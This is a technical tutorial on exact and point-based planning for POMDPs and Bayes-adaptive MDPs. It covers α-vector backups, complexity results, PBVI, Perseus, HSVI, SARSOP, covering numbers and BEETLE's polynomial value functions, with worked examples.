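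In a BAMDP, a backup builds each new α-vector from old ones. Choose an action a and, for each possible next state s′, one of the plans for the remaining steps, with α-vector αₛ′. The new plan has

α(θ) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a,θ) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ αₛ′(θ) ]

For "risky, then repeat only after a win" with θ = 0.2, a win has probability 0.2 and leads to 1 + 0.2, while a loss has probability 0.8 and leads to 0.55. The total is 0.24 + 0.44 = 0.68, as in the table. This calculation does not use the belief, which matters only when the agent chooses among the finished plans.

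### How many plans there are

Let N(k) be the number of α-vectors for k remaining steps, before removing any that are useless. A new plan combines one of |A| actions with one old plan for each of |O| observations, so

N(k+1) = |A| · N(k)^|O|

Smith and Simmons (2005) give the same worst-case formula in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*. With no steps left, there is a single vector of zeros. With two actions and two observations, the number of vectors grows from 1 to 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and 2,147,483,648 over five steps. With three observations instead, it grows from 1 to 2, 16, 8,192 and about 1.1 trillion, so four steps are already infeasible.

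The number of possible plans grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps, k. A k-step plan has one node for the first action, |O| nodes for the second, |O|² for the third and so on, so the number of nodes is exponential in k. Each node can hold any of |A| actions. With two actions and two observations, a five-step plan has 31 nodes, which gives 2³¹ possible plans.

In a BAMDP, the observation is the next physical state, so |O| is the number of states an action can lead to. An environment where each action has only two or three possible results is much easier to solve than one where any state can follow any other. When θ is continuous, the α-functions also become longer with each backup, because every step multiplies them by another unknown probability.

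### How many beliefs can arise

An agent that starts from a known prior needs values only for the hyperstates it might reach, rather than for every belief. There are far fewer of these hyperstates than there are plans.

Suppose one unknown probability has a Beta prior. After t trials there are 2ᵗ possible sequences of wins and losses but only t + 1 possible posteriors, one for each number of wins.

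| Steps or trials | Conditional plans | Sequences of results | Distinct posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 128 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 2,147,483,648 | 32 | 6 |

In a five-step version of the safe-or-risky problem, the agent has at most four earlier trials to consider, and these can produce only 15 different beliefs. Since the agent may have played safe on some steps, the same belief can occur with different numbers of steps left, which makes 35 combinations of belief and steps left. Each one requires comparing only two actions, so a person can do the whole calculation by hand, although there are more than two billion plans.

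With several unknown probabilities, the grid of possible counts has more dimensions. If there are d counts and at most t observed transitions, the number of combinations is at most the binomial coefficient

(t + d)! / (t! d!)

For a fixed d, this grows as a polynomial of degree d in t. Duff and Barto's example with two states and two actions has eight counts. Over 16 steps, the formula gives at most 735,471 combinations of counts, compared with about 4.3 billion sequences of actions and results. The same formula gives the size of the table for allocating 16 attempts among four questions, since each question has two counts.

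Polynomial growth is less reassuring when d is large. An MDP with ten states and four actions has 400 counts if every transition is possible. For a plan of ten steps, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ combinations, but there are only about 10¹⁶ sequences of actions and results, so the formula guarantees no saving in this case. Merging histories with equal counts helps most when a few parameters govern a long series of decisions.

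The count of hyperstates also requires a prior that Bayes' rule updates by counting, and an agent that observes every physical state. The α-vectors require neither, and they give the solution for every prior, so an agent can change its prior without planning again.

### Pruning useless plans

Many plans are never the best choice, and an algorithm can delete them without changing the value function. In the two-model example there are eight policy trees for two steps, but only five different α-vectors. The safe action always has the same result, so trees that start with it and differ only in their response to the other result are equivalent. "Risky, then safe" also has the same values as "safe, then risky".

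Two of the five vectors are useless. "Risky, then repeat only after a loss" earns less than "risky, then repeat only after a win" under both models, so a direct comparison removes it. No single plan beats "safe, then risky" under both models, but its values, 0.75 and 1.35, are the averages of the values for always playing safe and always taking the risk. At every belief, one of those two plans is therefore at least as good.

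A linear program can detect such cases. Linear programs maximize a linear quantity under linear constraints, and efficient algorithms exist for solving them. To test an α-vector, the program finds the belief at which that vector has the largest advantage over all the others. If that advantage is not positive, the algorithm can delete the vector. For "safe, then risky", the most favourable belief is p = 0.483, and even there the plan is about 0.06 worse than the best alternatives.

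According to Spaan, the simplest exact method, which George Monahan described in 1982, generates every vector for the next step and then prunes the collection. Incremental pruning, from the late 1990s, avoids generating every vector by combining the old vectors for two observations, pruning the results, adding the vectors for a third observation, pruning again, and so on. With ten old vectors and four observations, the simple method generates 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations for each action. If 20 vectors survive each round of pruning, incremental pruning generates 100 + 200 + 200 = 500. Other methods, such as the witness algorithm in Littman's thesis, search for beliefs whose best vector is missing from the current collection.

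The savings can be large. In Silver's mouse problem, a full list would contain 2 plans with no observations left, 6 with one and 38 with two, but the cost functions he calculated have only 2 pieces, then 3, then 4 or 5 depending on which cage the mouse is in. Silver noted that the number of candidate matrices limits the method much more than the number of cages does. Another cage only lengthens the list of states, while another matrix adds a dimension to the belief.

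Pruning does not help if every plan is the best one for some belief. Suppose an agent enters one of 20 rooms at random. Each room has two doors, and the prize in room i is behind the left door with unknown probability θᵢ and otherwise behind the right door. The agent sees which room it is in and opens one door. A plan names a door for each room, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 plans. Each plan is strictly better than all the others under a belief that the prize in each room is probably behind the door the plan names, so an algorithm that computes the exact value function for all beliefs cannot delete any of them.

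An agent with a particular belief can solve this problem with 20 comparisons, by picking the more likely door in each room. The million vectors are needed only to cover all the other beliefs the agent might have had.

Smith and Simmons report that exact algorithms did not scale to larger problems despite clever pruning strategies.

### What the hardness theorem rules out

The difficulty comes from the problem itself, not just from the known algorithms. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal policy for a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and that an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the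 class. PSPACE includes all NP problems, such as deciding whether a set of cities has a tour shorter than a given length.

Polynomial memory is enough because a computer can explore the tree of possible histories one branch at a time. It follows a sequence of actions and observations to the end, passes the value back, and reuses the memory for the next branch, so it stores only the current branch and some running totals. However, with two actions and two observations, there are 4ᵏ branches for k steps, or about a trillion for 20 steps.

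The problem is hard because the agent's choices alternate with chance. The agent chooses an action, receives an observation determined by chance, and chooses again based on it. The value of each action therefore depends on the best response to every observation that could follow. Logical formulas of the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z…" have the same structure, and deciding whether they are true is the standard example of a PSPACE-complete problem.

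Unless P = PSPACE, which few complexity theorists believe, no algorithm solves every finite-horizon POMDP exactly in polynomial time, although such algorithms exist for fully observed MDPs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent with polynomial memory and polynomial time for each decision probably could not, in general, carry out an optimal policy.

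The theorem also limits what better pruning could achieve. Each linear program takes polynomial time, so if the number of useful vectors for each first action always stayed polynomial, incremental pruning would solve every finite-horizon problem in polynomial time, and P would equal PSPACE.

Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, point out that the theorem treats a horizon of k steps as an input of length k. They know of no exact classification when the horizon is written as an ordinary number, so that a million steps take only seven digits. With an infinite horizon, the exact problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves all cases. With discounting, an agent can still get as close as it likes to the optimal value by planning for a long enough finite horizon, but it then faces the same growth in the number of plans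 or histories.

Not every POMDP is hard. The five-step safe-or-risky problem has 35 cases, and the problem with 20 rooms is easy for any given belief. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) concerns a restricted class for which the running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Hardness for POMDPs in general also does not automatically carry over to BAMDPs, in which the hidden part never changes. However, *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) reports PSPACE-completeness for finite lists of models when the agent maximizes its worst-case return.

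Planning remains hard if the agent may use only policies with a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best such policy is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies within PSPACE and contains all of NP. Even calculating the expected reward of one given small policy is hard, because it requires adding up the results of exponentially many histories.

Approximation has similar limits. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the optimum. For some kinds, no polynomial-time algorithm can give this guarantee. An approximate method can still work well on many problems, but it probably cannot both run in polynomial time and guarantee near-optimal reward on all of them.

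## Planning only at sampled beliefs, 2003 to 2008

Exact methods compute a plan for every belief an agent might hold, but an agent with a known prior will hold only some of them. Point-based value iteration saves work by performing backups only at a finite sample of beliefs and keeping one α-vector for each. Some exact algorithms had used backups at single beliefs since the 1970s, but as one step in a search that covered every belief. PBVI, the algorithm that gave the method its name, appeared in 2003, and *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) describes it in full.

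The method works best if the agent can reach few beliefs, or if those it can reach lie close together. In the example where θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, suppose the agent starts with p = 0.5, where p is the probability that θ = 0.8. A win multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and a loss divides them by four, so the belief depends only on the number of wins minus the number of losses. If this difference is one, p is 0.8; if it is two, p is 0.941; and if it is three, p is 0.985. Over four trials the agent can hold only nine beliefs, although p could in principle be any number between 0 and 1.

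An α-vector is also useful beyond the belief at which the planner found it. The plan "risky, then repeat only after a win" is the best two-step plan at p = 0.5 and at every other p from 0.483 to 0.848. Outside that range, the agent can still follow the plan and earn the expected reward given by the vector. A planner that has missed a better plan will therefore underestimate what the agent could earn, but it will not overestimate it.

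Older methods that place a grid over the beliefs lack this property, because they store only the values at the grid points and interpolate between them. In the two-model example, the optimal values at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 are 1.115 and 1.48. Interpolation gives 1.2975 at p = 0.7, but the optimal value there is only 1.289.

### A backup at one belief

To back up a belief b, the planner starts from the α-vectors it already has for the remaining steps.

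1. For each action and each observation that could follow, it computes the new belief b′ with Bayes' rule and finds the old α-vector with the highest value at b′.
2. For each action, it combines the vectors it has found, one per observation, into a single new α-vector, using the same formula as an exact backup.
3. It compares the new vectors, one per action, and keeps the one with the highest value at b.

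An exact backup can't make the choice in step 1, because the best continuation depends on the belief. With ten old vectors, two actions and four observations, an exact backup can build 20,000 new vectors before pruning, while a point-based backup at ten beliefs builds 20 and keeps at most ten, one for each belief. It often keeps fewer, because neighbouring beliefs produce the same vector.

A sweep performs this backup at every sampled belief. Let |S| be the number of hidden states, |B| the number of sampled beliefs and |Γ| the number of old vectors. PBVI shares some of the work among beliefs by first carrying each old vector back through each action and observation. This produces |A||O||Γ| vectors with |S| entries, and each entry is a sum over |S| next states, so the cost is |S|²|A||O||Γ|. Then, for each belief, action and observation, the planner compares |Γ| of these vectors, and each comparison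 takes |S| multiplications. Since |Γ| is at most |B| after the first sweep, the total cost of a sweep is on the order of

|S|²|A||O||B| + |S||A||O||B|²

Planning for k steps takes k sweeps, so computation grows linearly with the horizon instead of doubly exponentially. For a problem with 870 states, 5 actions, 30 observations and 256 sampled beliefs, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations per sweep. Pineau and colleagues estimate that one exact backup of the same problem could produce more than 10²⁰ vectors before pruning.

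A sweep takes less computation in a BAMDP with a finite list of candidate models. The agent sees the next physical state and θ never changes, so each sum over next states has a single term, and |S|² in the formula becomes |S|.

### Three beliefs in the two-model example

Suppose the planner samples p = 0.1, p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 in the two-model example. With one step left, the safe action is best at the first two beliefs and the risky action at the third. The first sweep therefore keeps two α-vectors, (0.55, 0.55) for the safe action and (0.2, 0.8) for the risky one.

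In the second sweep at p = 0.5, a win after the risky action raises the belief to 0.8, where the risky vector is worth 0.68 and the safe one 0.55. A loss lowers the belief to 0.2, where the risky vector is worth only 0.32. The planner therefore combines "risky after a win" with "safe after a loss" and gets the vector (0.68, 1.55), which is worth 1.115 at p = 0.5. Starting with the safe action is worth at most 1.10.

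| Sampled belief | Best plan with a safe first action | Best plan with a risky first action | Plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | Safe, then safe: 1.10 | Risky, then safe: 0.81 | Safe, then safe |
| p = 0.5 | Safe, then safe: 1.10 | Risky, then repeat only after a win: 1.115 | Risky, then repeat only after a win |
| p = 0.9 | Safe, then risky: 1.29 | Risky, then risky: 1.48 | Risky, then risky |

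These are the same three plans that survived exact pruning, so the result is optimal at every belief, including those outside the sample. The planner built "safe, then risky" as a candidate and discarded it without a linear program. It never built "risky, then repeat only after a loss", because that plan is not a sensible response at any of the three beliefs.

The result depends on which beliefs are sampled. If the sample omits p = 0.5, the planner keeps only the plans for always playing safe and always taking the risk. An agent at p = 0.5 then plays safe twice and never explores, which lowers its expected reward by 0.015. The loss is largest at p = 0.583, where it is 0.0875.

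### Bounding the error

Pineau and colleagues prove a bound on such losses. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each hidden state. This distance is at most 2, and in the two-model example it equals 2|p − p′|. Let δ be the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one.

Consider the belief b′ where a single sweep makes its largest error, and let b be the nearest sampled belief. The sweep kept the vector α, which is the best at b, but it missed α′, which is the best at b′. Writing α · b for the value of α at b, we have

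error ≤ α′ · b′ − α · b′ ≤ α′ · b′ − α · b′ + α · b − α′ · b = (α′ − α) · (b′ − b)

The second inequality holds because α is at least as good as α′ at b, so the sum of the two added terms is not negative. The entries of α and α′ are discounted returns, so they cannot differ by more than D = (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ), where Rmax and Rmin are the highest and lowest possible rewards. The error of one sweep is therefore at most Dδ.

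The next sweep discounts the errors already in the value function by γ and adds a new error of at most Dδ. If εₖ is the largest error after k sweeps, then

εₖ ≤ Dδ + γεₖ₋₁ ≤ Dδ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = (Rmax − Rmin) δ / (1 − γ)²

This compares the result with exact planning over the same k steps. If the real horizon is infinite, stopping after k sweeps adds an error proportional to γᵏ.

The bound guarantees a good policy when the sample is dense enough, but it gives little information about samples of a practical size. In the two-model example, δ is 0.8 if the sample contains only p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 and the agent may start from any belief. The two-step version of the argument then allows an error of 0.8 in the first sweep and 1.6 in the second, or 2.4 altogether, although the agent cannot earn more than 2 in total and the actual error is at most 0.0875. With γ = 0.95, the general bound is no better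 than the trivial bound D unless δ is below 0.05.

The bound is so loose because it is calculated for the worst case, in which every sweep misses a plan that differs from the chosen one by the full range of possible returns, at the belief farthest from the sample. Plans that are best at neighbouring beliefs usually have similar returns. Pineau and colleagues call their bound "quite loose" but find that it falls as performance improves, which makes it useful for deciding where to add beliefs.

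Making δ small requires a large sample if the agent can reach most of the possible beliefs. With n hidden states, beliefs form a space of n − 1 dimensions, so halving δ multiplies the required sample by about 2ⁿ⁻¹. That is twice as many beliefs for two candidate models and about a million times as many for 21. A sweep takes polynomial time in the size of the sample, but the sample needed to guarantee a given accuracy can be exponentially large in n.

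Smith and Simmons relax this requirement for beliefs that the agent can reach only after many steps, where discounting makes errors less important. A parameter p̂ between 0 and 1 controls how much wider the spacing can be there, but using it replaces γ in the bound with the larger number γ^(1−p̂). With γ = 0.95 and p̂ = 0.5, the spacing can be 3.6 times as wide for beliefs 50 steps away, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² rises from 400 to about 1,560. Their analysis uses only the number of steps to a belief, not the probability of reaching it. They also tried giving less weight to improbable beliefs, which seemed closer to what works in practice, but could not prove convergence with this weighting.

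### Choosing the sample

PBVI starts with the agent's initial belief, performs a series of sweeps, roughly doubles the number of sampled beliefs, and repeats. A user can stop it at any time and take the latest policy. If the first α-vector is low enough, with every entry equal to Rmin/(1 − γ), extra beliefs and sweeps never lower the value function. The policy can still get worse for a while, as Pineau and colleagues saw in one of their maze problems.

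They compared five ways to add beliefs. The simplest picks beliefs at random from the whole space. Another simulates one step from each belief already in the sample, once for each action, and keeps the result farthest from the existing sample. The most successful, greedy error reduction, estimates an error bound at each belief one step away from the sample and weights it by the probability of reaching that belief. The bound depends on the belief's distance from the sample and on how good the current value function is there.

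The differences mattered most in a problem called Tag, which became a standard benchmark. A robot chases an opponent that usually moves away through a grid of 29 cells, and sees it only when they are in the same cell. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each move, 10 for trying to tag the opponent in the right cell, and −10 for trying in a wrong one. With random beliefs, the robot's performance did not improve even after the sample grew past 4,000. With greedy error reduction, 256 beliefs were enough for an average discounted reward of −6.75. Choosing the beliefs took less than 1% of the time that the backups took, so there was little reason to use a faster rule.

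Perseus, first published in 2004, collects a large sample of beliefs by letting a simulated agent act at random, then saves time by backing up only some of them (Spaan and Vlassis, 2011). In each round, it picks one belief at random and backs it up. If the new vector is no better than the old value at that belief, it keeps the old vector. It then crosses off every belief whose value is at least as high as before, picks another from the rest, and continues until none are left. On Tag, a sample of 10,000 beliefs led to only 280 α-vectors and an average reward of −6.17.

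In the two-model example, suppose Perseus has finished the first sweep and happens to pick p = 0.5 next. The new vector, (0.68, 1.55), raises the value at p = 0.1 from 0.55 to 0.767 and the value at p = 0.9 from 0.74 to 1.463. The value has now improved at all three beliefs, so the round ends after a single backup. But the value at p = 0.1 is still far below 1.10, the value of the best two-step plan there. Further rounds correct this in problems with an unlimited horizon, for which Spaan and Vlassis designed the algorithm. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, a round of Perseus does not correspond to one more step of planning.

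Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), by Smith and Simmons, uses upper and lower bounds on the optimal value to choose beliefs. The α-vectors provide the lower bound. The upper bound starts as the value the agent could achieve if it could see the hidden state, which can only help it, and the planner then tightens this bound. Each round follows one path into the future from the initial belief. At each belief on the path, the planner takes the action with the highest upper bound. Exploring that action either improves the value estimate for the best action or lowers the bound of an action that wrongly looked best. The planner then follows the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds.

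To reach an accuracy of ε at the initial belief, HSVI ends the path once the gap after t steps is no more than ε/γᵗ, which is 13 times ε at γ = 0.95 and t = 50. It then backs up the beliefs along the path in reverse order, so that improvements at later beliefs carry back to the initial one. When the gap at the initial belief is below ε, the policy is guaranteed to be within ε of the optimum. Neither PBVI nor Perseus provides such a guarantee for the specific problem being solved. On large problems, however, HSVI's upper bound falls slowly, and the gap may remain wide long after the policy has stopped improving.

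Smith and Simmons tested an improved version, HSVI2, on RockSample, a problem close to planning with unknown parameters. A rover is given the locations of eight rocks on a seven-by-seven grid and has to find out which are valuable, using a sensor that becomes less accurate with distance, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible answers. HSVI2 took about six seconds to exceed the reward that the first version had reached in over 10,000 seconds, and even after allowing for a faster computer it was more than 300 times as fast. Most of the speedup came from better programming. For example, HSVI2 computes only the entries of an α-vector that matter at the belief in question. This also helps in any BAMDP, since the agent always observes its physical state and can ignore the entries for all others.

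### Covering numbers

By 2005, point-based planners were finding good policies for Tag in under a minute, although its beliefs have hundreds of dimensions. Hsu, Lee and Rong, in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, found that Tag's reachable beliefs span at least 860 dimensions, so the planners' speed can't be explained by those beliefs occupying only a few dimensions.

Hsu and colleagues proposed a different measure, the δ-covering number of a set of beliefs, which is the smallest number of balls of radius δ that together contain the set. A long curve that winds through hundreds of dimensions can still have a small covering number. They proved that if the reachable beliefs have covering number C, a planner can approximate the optimal value at the initial belief in time that grows roughly as C², provided δ is small enough for the desired accuracy.

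The proof describes an algorithm. It searches the tree of possible futures to a fixed depth and stores the values it computes, separately for each level of the tree. When it arrives at a belief within δ of one already stored at the same level, it copies that value and goes no further. Discounting limits the depth of the tree, and the covering number limits how many beliefs the algorithm must expand at each level. If no reward exceeds Rmax in size, an error of at most ε requires

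δ = (1 − γ)² ε / (2γRmax)

and a depth h at which γʰ = (1 − γ)ε / (2Rmax). Copying values then contributes at most ε/2 to the error, and cutting off the tree contributes the other half.

The two-model example has a very small covering number even if the trials never end. Let γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, which is 5% of the largest possible return of 20. The formulas give a depth of 72 steps and δ ≈ 0.0013. An agent that starts from p = 0.5 can see about 5 × 10²¹ sequences of wins and losses in 72 trials. However, its belief depends only on wins minus losses, and once the difference reaches five in either direction, p is within 0.001 of 0 or 1. One ball covers the beliefs near 0, another covers those near 1, and nine more cover the beliefs in between, so the covering number is 11. It helps that the unknown parameter never changes, because the beliefs then cluster near certainty as evidence accumulates.

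The theorem guarantees a running time polynomial in the covering number, but that number can be exponential in the number of hidden states, so the theorem doesn't contradict the hardness results for POMDPs in general. A problem is easier when observations rule out most hidden states or when the agent can see some of the state variables, because both reduce the covering number. In Tag, the robot knows its own position, so the reachable beliefs form a collection of sets, one for each position, with about 29 dimensions each.

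For a BAMDP with m candidate models, the argument that Hsu and colleagues use for visible variables gives a covering number of at most |S|(m/δ)ᵐ, where |S| now counts only physical states. This bound grows linearly with the number of physical states but exponentially with the number of models. Such bounds can be far too pessimistic. For Tag with δ = 0.1, the corresponding formula gives about 10⁷³. This is far smaller than a bound that ignores the visible position, but it still cannot explain why planners succeed within seconds. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that on several small benchmarks the covering number of the reachable beliefs predicts difficulty far better than the number of states.

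Many reachable beliefs arise only if the agent acts foolishly, so the beliefs that an optimal policy can reach may have a smaller covering number than the full reachable set. Hsu and colleagues proved that even when this smaller number is low and a short list of α-vectors could describe an optimal policy, approximating the optimal value to within a fixed percentage remains NP-hard. If a planner is given a set of beliefs that covers those an optimal policy reaches, however, it can compute the approximation in time polynomial in the size of that set. The main difficulty is therefore finding the right beliefs without already knowing the policy that leads to them.

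### SARSOP and the benchmark record

Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008) built the planner SARSOP ("successive approximations of the reachable space under optimal policies") around this result. Like HSVI, it keeps two bounds and follows paths from the initial belief, but it does more to keep its samples near the beliefs that an optimal policy would reach. If the upper bound for one action falls below the lower bound for another, the first action cannot be optimal, and SARSOP deletes every sampled belief that follows from it. It also deletes α-vectors that are no longer best near any remaining belief, although an exact planner would have to keep some of them for beliefs elsewhere.

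HSVI can waste computation by following paths too far, or stop just before a large reward. To decide whether to continue, SARSOP predicts the value of a new belief from the values of earlier beliefs with similar uncertainty and similar initial upper bounds. It goes deeper if the predicted value would raise the lower bound at the initial belief. A wrong prediction affects only where SARSOP samples, so the bounds remain valid.

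The results on Tag are now of historical interest, but they show how fast the field progressed in five years. The figures for the first PBVI and for Perseus come from Spaan and Vlassis, and those for HSVI2 and SARSOP come from Kurniawati and colleagues.

| Planner | Average discounted reward on Tag | Planning time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PBVI, 2003 version | −9.18 | 180,880 |
| PBVI with greedy error reduction | −6.75 | 8,946 |
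| Perseus | −6.17 | 1,670 |
| HSVI2 | −6.40 | 7,200 |
| SARSOP | −6.13 | 6 |

Planning time fell by a factor of 30,000, but that figure overstates the progress in algorithms. The teams used different computers and programming languages, and the first PBVI was not a polished program. The comparison between the last two rows is fairer because both planners ran on the same machine. After six seconds, HSVI2 had reached only −7.43. But HSVI2 was faster on RockSample, where it took 250 seconds to reach the reward that SARSOP reached in 400, because its method of computing only the relevant entries works especially well there.

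### Robots and inspections

Many of the early applications were in robotics. Pineau and colleagues simulated a robot that has to find a patient in a nursing home and deliver a message. In one run, the robot comes to the door of a room, goes in, finds nobody, and returns to the same spot in the corridor. It then passes the door and finds the patient at the far end of the corridor. Planning over beliefs lets the robot act differently at the same position because its belief about where the patient is has changed. The policy worked even though the simulator did not follow the planner's model exactly, since movements sometimes went wrong and the robot was not always sure of its position.

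They also gave the task to Q-MDP, a much faster method that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. The robot using Q-MDP went most of the way down the corridor, turned back, and stopped outside the room. It now believed the patient was equally likely to be in the room or in either part of the corridor, so no direction looked better than the others. The same assumption removes any reason to explore in the two-model example. At p = 0.5, an agent that expects to know θ after any first action values the second step at 0.675 whichever action it takes, so it prefers the safe action, which has an immediate reward of 0.55 instead of 0.5.

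Kurniawati and colleagues tested SARSOP on a task in which the map is unknown. A robot has to cross a river after a flood, and at most two of the bridges still stand. It can take a long way round or risk a shortcut. The possible maps bring the number of states to 15,517. SARSOP earned an average reward of 1.58 million after 90 minutes of planning, compared with 1.43 million for HSVI2 after two hours. Kurniawati and colleagues warn that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of uncertain features on the map, so the method still could not plan for a robot that knew nothing about its surroundings.

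Inspection and maintenance are a natural use outside robotics. Spaan describes a bridge section that may be deteriorating. Closing the bridge for an inspection costs money, while waiting risks a failure. If an inspection reveals the true condition and the rate of deterioration is known, the belief depends only on what the last inspection found and how long ago it was. With five levels of wear and at most 50 periods between inspections, the agent can hold about 250 different beliefs, few enough for a planner to include them all. The problem is harder if the rate is unknown, because each inspection also changes the belief about the rate, so the current belief depends on earlier inspections as well as the last one.

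## Value functions as polynomials in the unknown probabilities, 2006

A point-based planner can store an α-vector as a list of numbers only if the hidden quantity has finitely many possible values. When the hidden quantity is a probability θ that can be any number between 0 and 1, the planner needs a formula for each α-function. Backing up one of these functions must produce a function of the same kind, not a more complicated kind, or the planner can't repeat the procedure at the next step.

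Duff showed in 2002 that the value function for unknown transition probabilities is still a maximum of functions that are linear in the belief. This established that α-functions exist, but there was still no convenient way to write them down. Porta, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) warn in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Continuous POMDPs* that functions over continuous spaces cannot always be described by a few parameters.

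Discretizing θ avoids the question, but the number of hidden states then grows exponentially with the number of unknown distributions. If each unknown distribution may take one of N values, a problem with |S| physical states and k unknown distributions has |S|Nᵏ hidden states. With five physical states and N = 100, one unknown distribution gives 500 hidden states, two give 50,000, and ten give 5 × 10²⁰.

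The alternative is to find a family of functions for which backing up any member gives another member. Porta and Spaan (2005) found one for robots that are unsure of their position. If the movements, sensor readings and rewards are described by Gaussians, every α-function is a weighted sum of Gaussians. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) later used piecewise constant functions for the same purpose. For unknown transition probabilities, Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues proved in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2006) that the α-functions are polynomials in those probabilities.

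### Why a backup turns polynomials into polynomials

A monomial is a number multiplied by whole powers of the unknown probabilities, such as 3θ₁²θ₂, and a polynomial is a sum of monomials. Write θ(s,a,s′) for the unknown probability that action a leads from s to s′. The formula for backing up an α-function is then

α(θ) = Σₛ′ θ(s,a,s′) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ αₛ′(θ) ]

where αₛ′ is the α-function of the plan that the agent follows after reaching s′. The proof is by induction on the number of remaining steps.

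1. With no steps left, the agent earns nothing. The only α-function is zero, which is a polynomial.
2. Suppose that every α-function for k steps is a polynomial. Multiplying αₛ′ by γ changes only its coefficients, and adding the reward R(s,a,s′) changes only its constant term.
3. Multiplying the result by θ(s,a,s′) raises the power of that probability by one in every monomial.
4. The sum over next states is a sum of polynomials, so every α-function for k + 1 steps is also a polynomial.

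Each backup raises the degree by at most one, so an α-function for k steps has degree at most k. The proof doesn't depend on the prior, because the formula doesn't contain the belief. The proof also holds when some transition probabilities are known constants or polynomials in a smaller set of parameters. With an unlimited horizon, it applies to every finite stage of value iteration, and the values at these stages converge to the optimal value.

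To find the value at a belief, the planner averages each polynomial over the belief and then takes the largest average. The paper follows this order, but Poupart and colleagues' slides about the theorem use a shorthand that takes the maximum separately at each θ. Read literally, the shorthand describes an agent that chooses its plan after learning θ. In the two-step problem with a safe reward of 0.55, it would give 1.3025 under the flat prior instead of the correct 1.108.

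### The polynomials for the two-step problem

With one step left, the safe action has the α-function 0.55 and the risky action has the α-function θ. To build "risky, then repeat only after a win", the planner attaches θ to a win and 0.55 to a loss:

θ(1 + θ) + (1 − θ)(0 + 0.55) = 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ²

The other plans follow in the same way. To average them over a Beta(m,n) belief, the planner needs only the averages of θ and θ²:

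average of θ = m / (m + n)

average of θ² = m(m + 1) / [(m + n)(m + n + 1)]

Under the flat prior, Beta(1,1), these are 1/2 and 1/3. Under Beta(2,2), they are 1/2 and 3/10.

| Plan | Polynomial | Average under Beta(1,1) | Average under Beta(2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then safe | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| One safe and one risky action, in either order | 0.55 + θ | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Risky, then risky | 2θ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
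| Risky, then repeat only after a win | 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ² | 1.108 | 1.075 |
| Risky, then repeat only after a loss | 2.55θ − θ² | 0.942 | 0.975 |

The best averages, 0.55 + 0.225 + 0.333 ≈ 1.108 under the flat prior and 1.10 under Beta(2,2), match the direct calculations.

Only the two plans that respond to the first result have value polynomials containing θ². The other plans' polynomials have degree one, so their expected values depend only on the mean of the belief. The expected value of θ² also depends on how uncertain the agent is about θ, which certainty equivalence ignores.

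Another backup extends the best plan to three steps. After a win, the agent follows "risky, then repeat only after a win" for the remaining two steps, and after a loss it plays safe twice:

θ(1 + 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ²) + (1 − θ) · 1.10 = 1.10 + 0.45θ + 0.45θ² + θ³

The average of θ³ under the flat prior is 1/4, so the plan is worth 1.10 + 0.225 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 1.725, which is again the Bayes-optimal value.

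### BEETLE

Poupart and colleagues used the theorem to build a planner called BEETLE, for "Bayesian Exploration Exploitation Tradeoff in LEarning". It extends Perseus, the point-based method of Spaan and Vlassis, to work with polynomials instead of lists of numbers.

Before the agent starts work, BEETLE simulates several runs of a random or other default policy. After each simulated transition, it adds one to the matching Dirichlet count. This produces a sample of hyperstates (s,b) that the agent could reach. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that the planner can keep a separate set of α-functions for each physical state, since the agent always knows which state it is in.

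BEETLE performs backups at these hyperstates using the same steps as other point-based methods, and stores each new polynomial with its first action. In the two-step problem, it can build 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ² in two sweeps from a sample of Beta(1,1), Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2).

Most of the computation is done before the agent acts in the real environment. After each transition, the agent adds one to a count, averages the stored polynomials for its current state over its belief, and takes the action attached to the one with the highest average. This requires no numerical integration, because for independent Dirichlet beliefs the average of a monomial is a product of fractions like those above. A certainty-equivalent agent, in contrast, has to solve an MDP between actions.

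Poupart and colleagues argue that planning in advance suits robots, elevators and devices that assist people. A computer in a laboratory can spend hours on planning, but the device must often respond within a fraction of a second. The policy never changes while the agent works, but the agent still learns, because each observation changes its belief and the policy assigns actions to beliefs.

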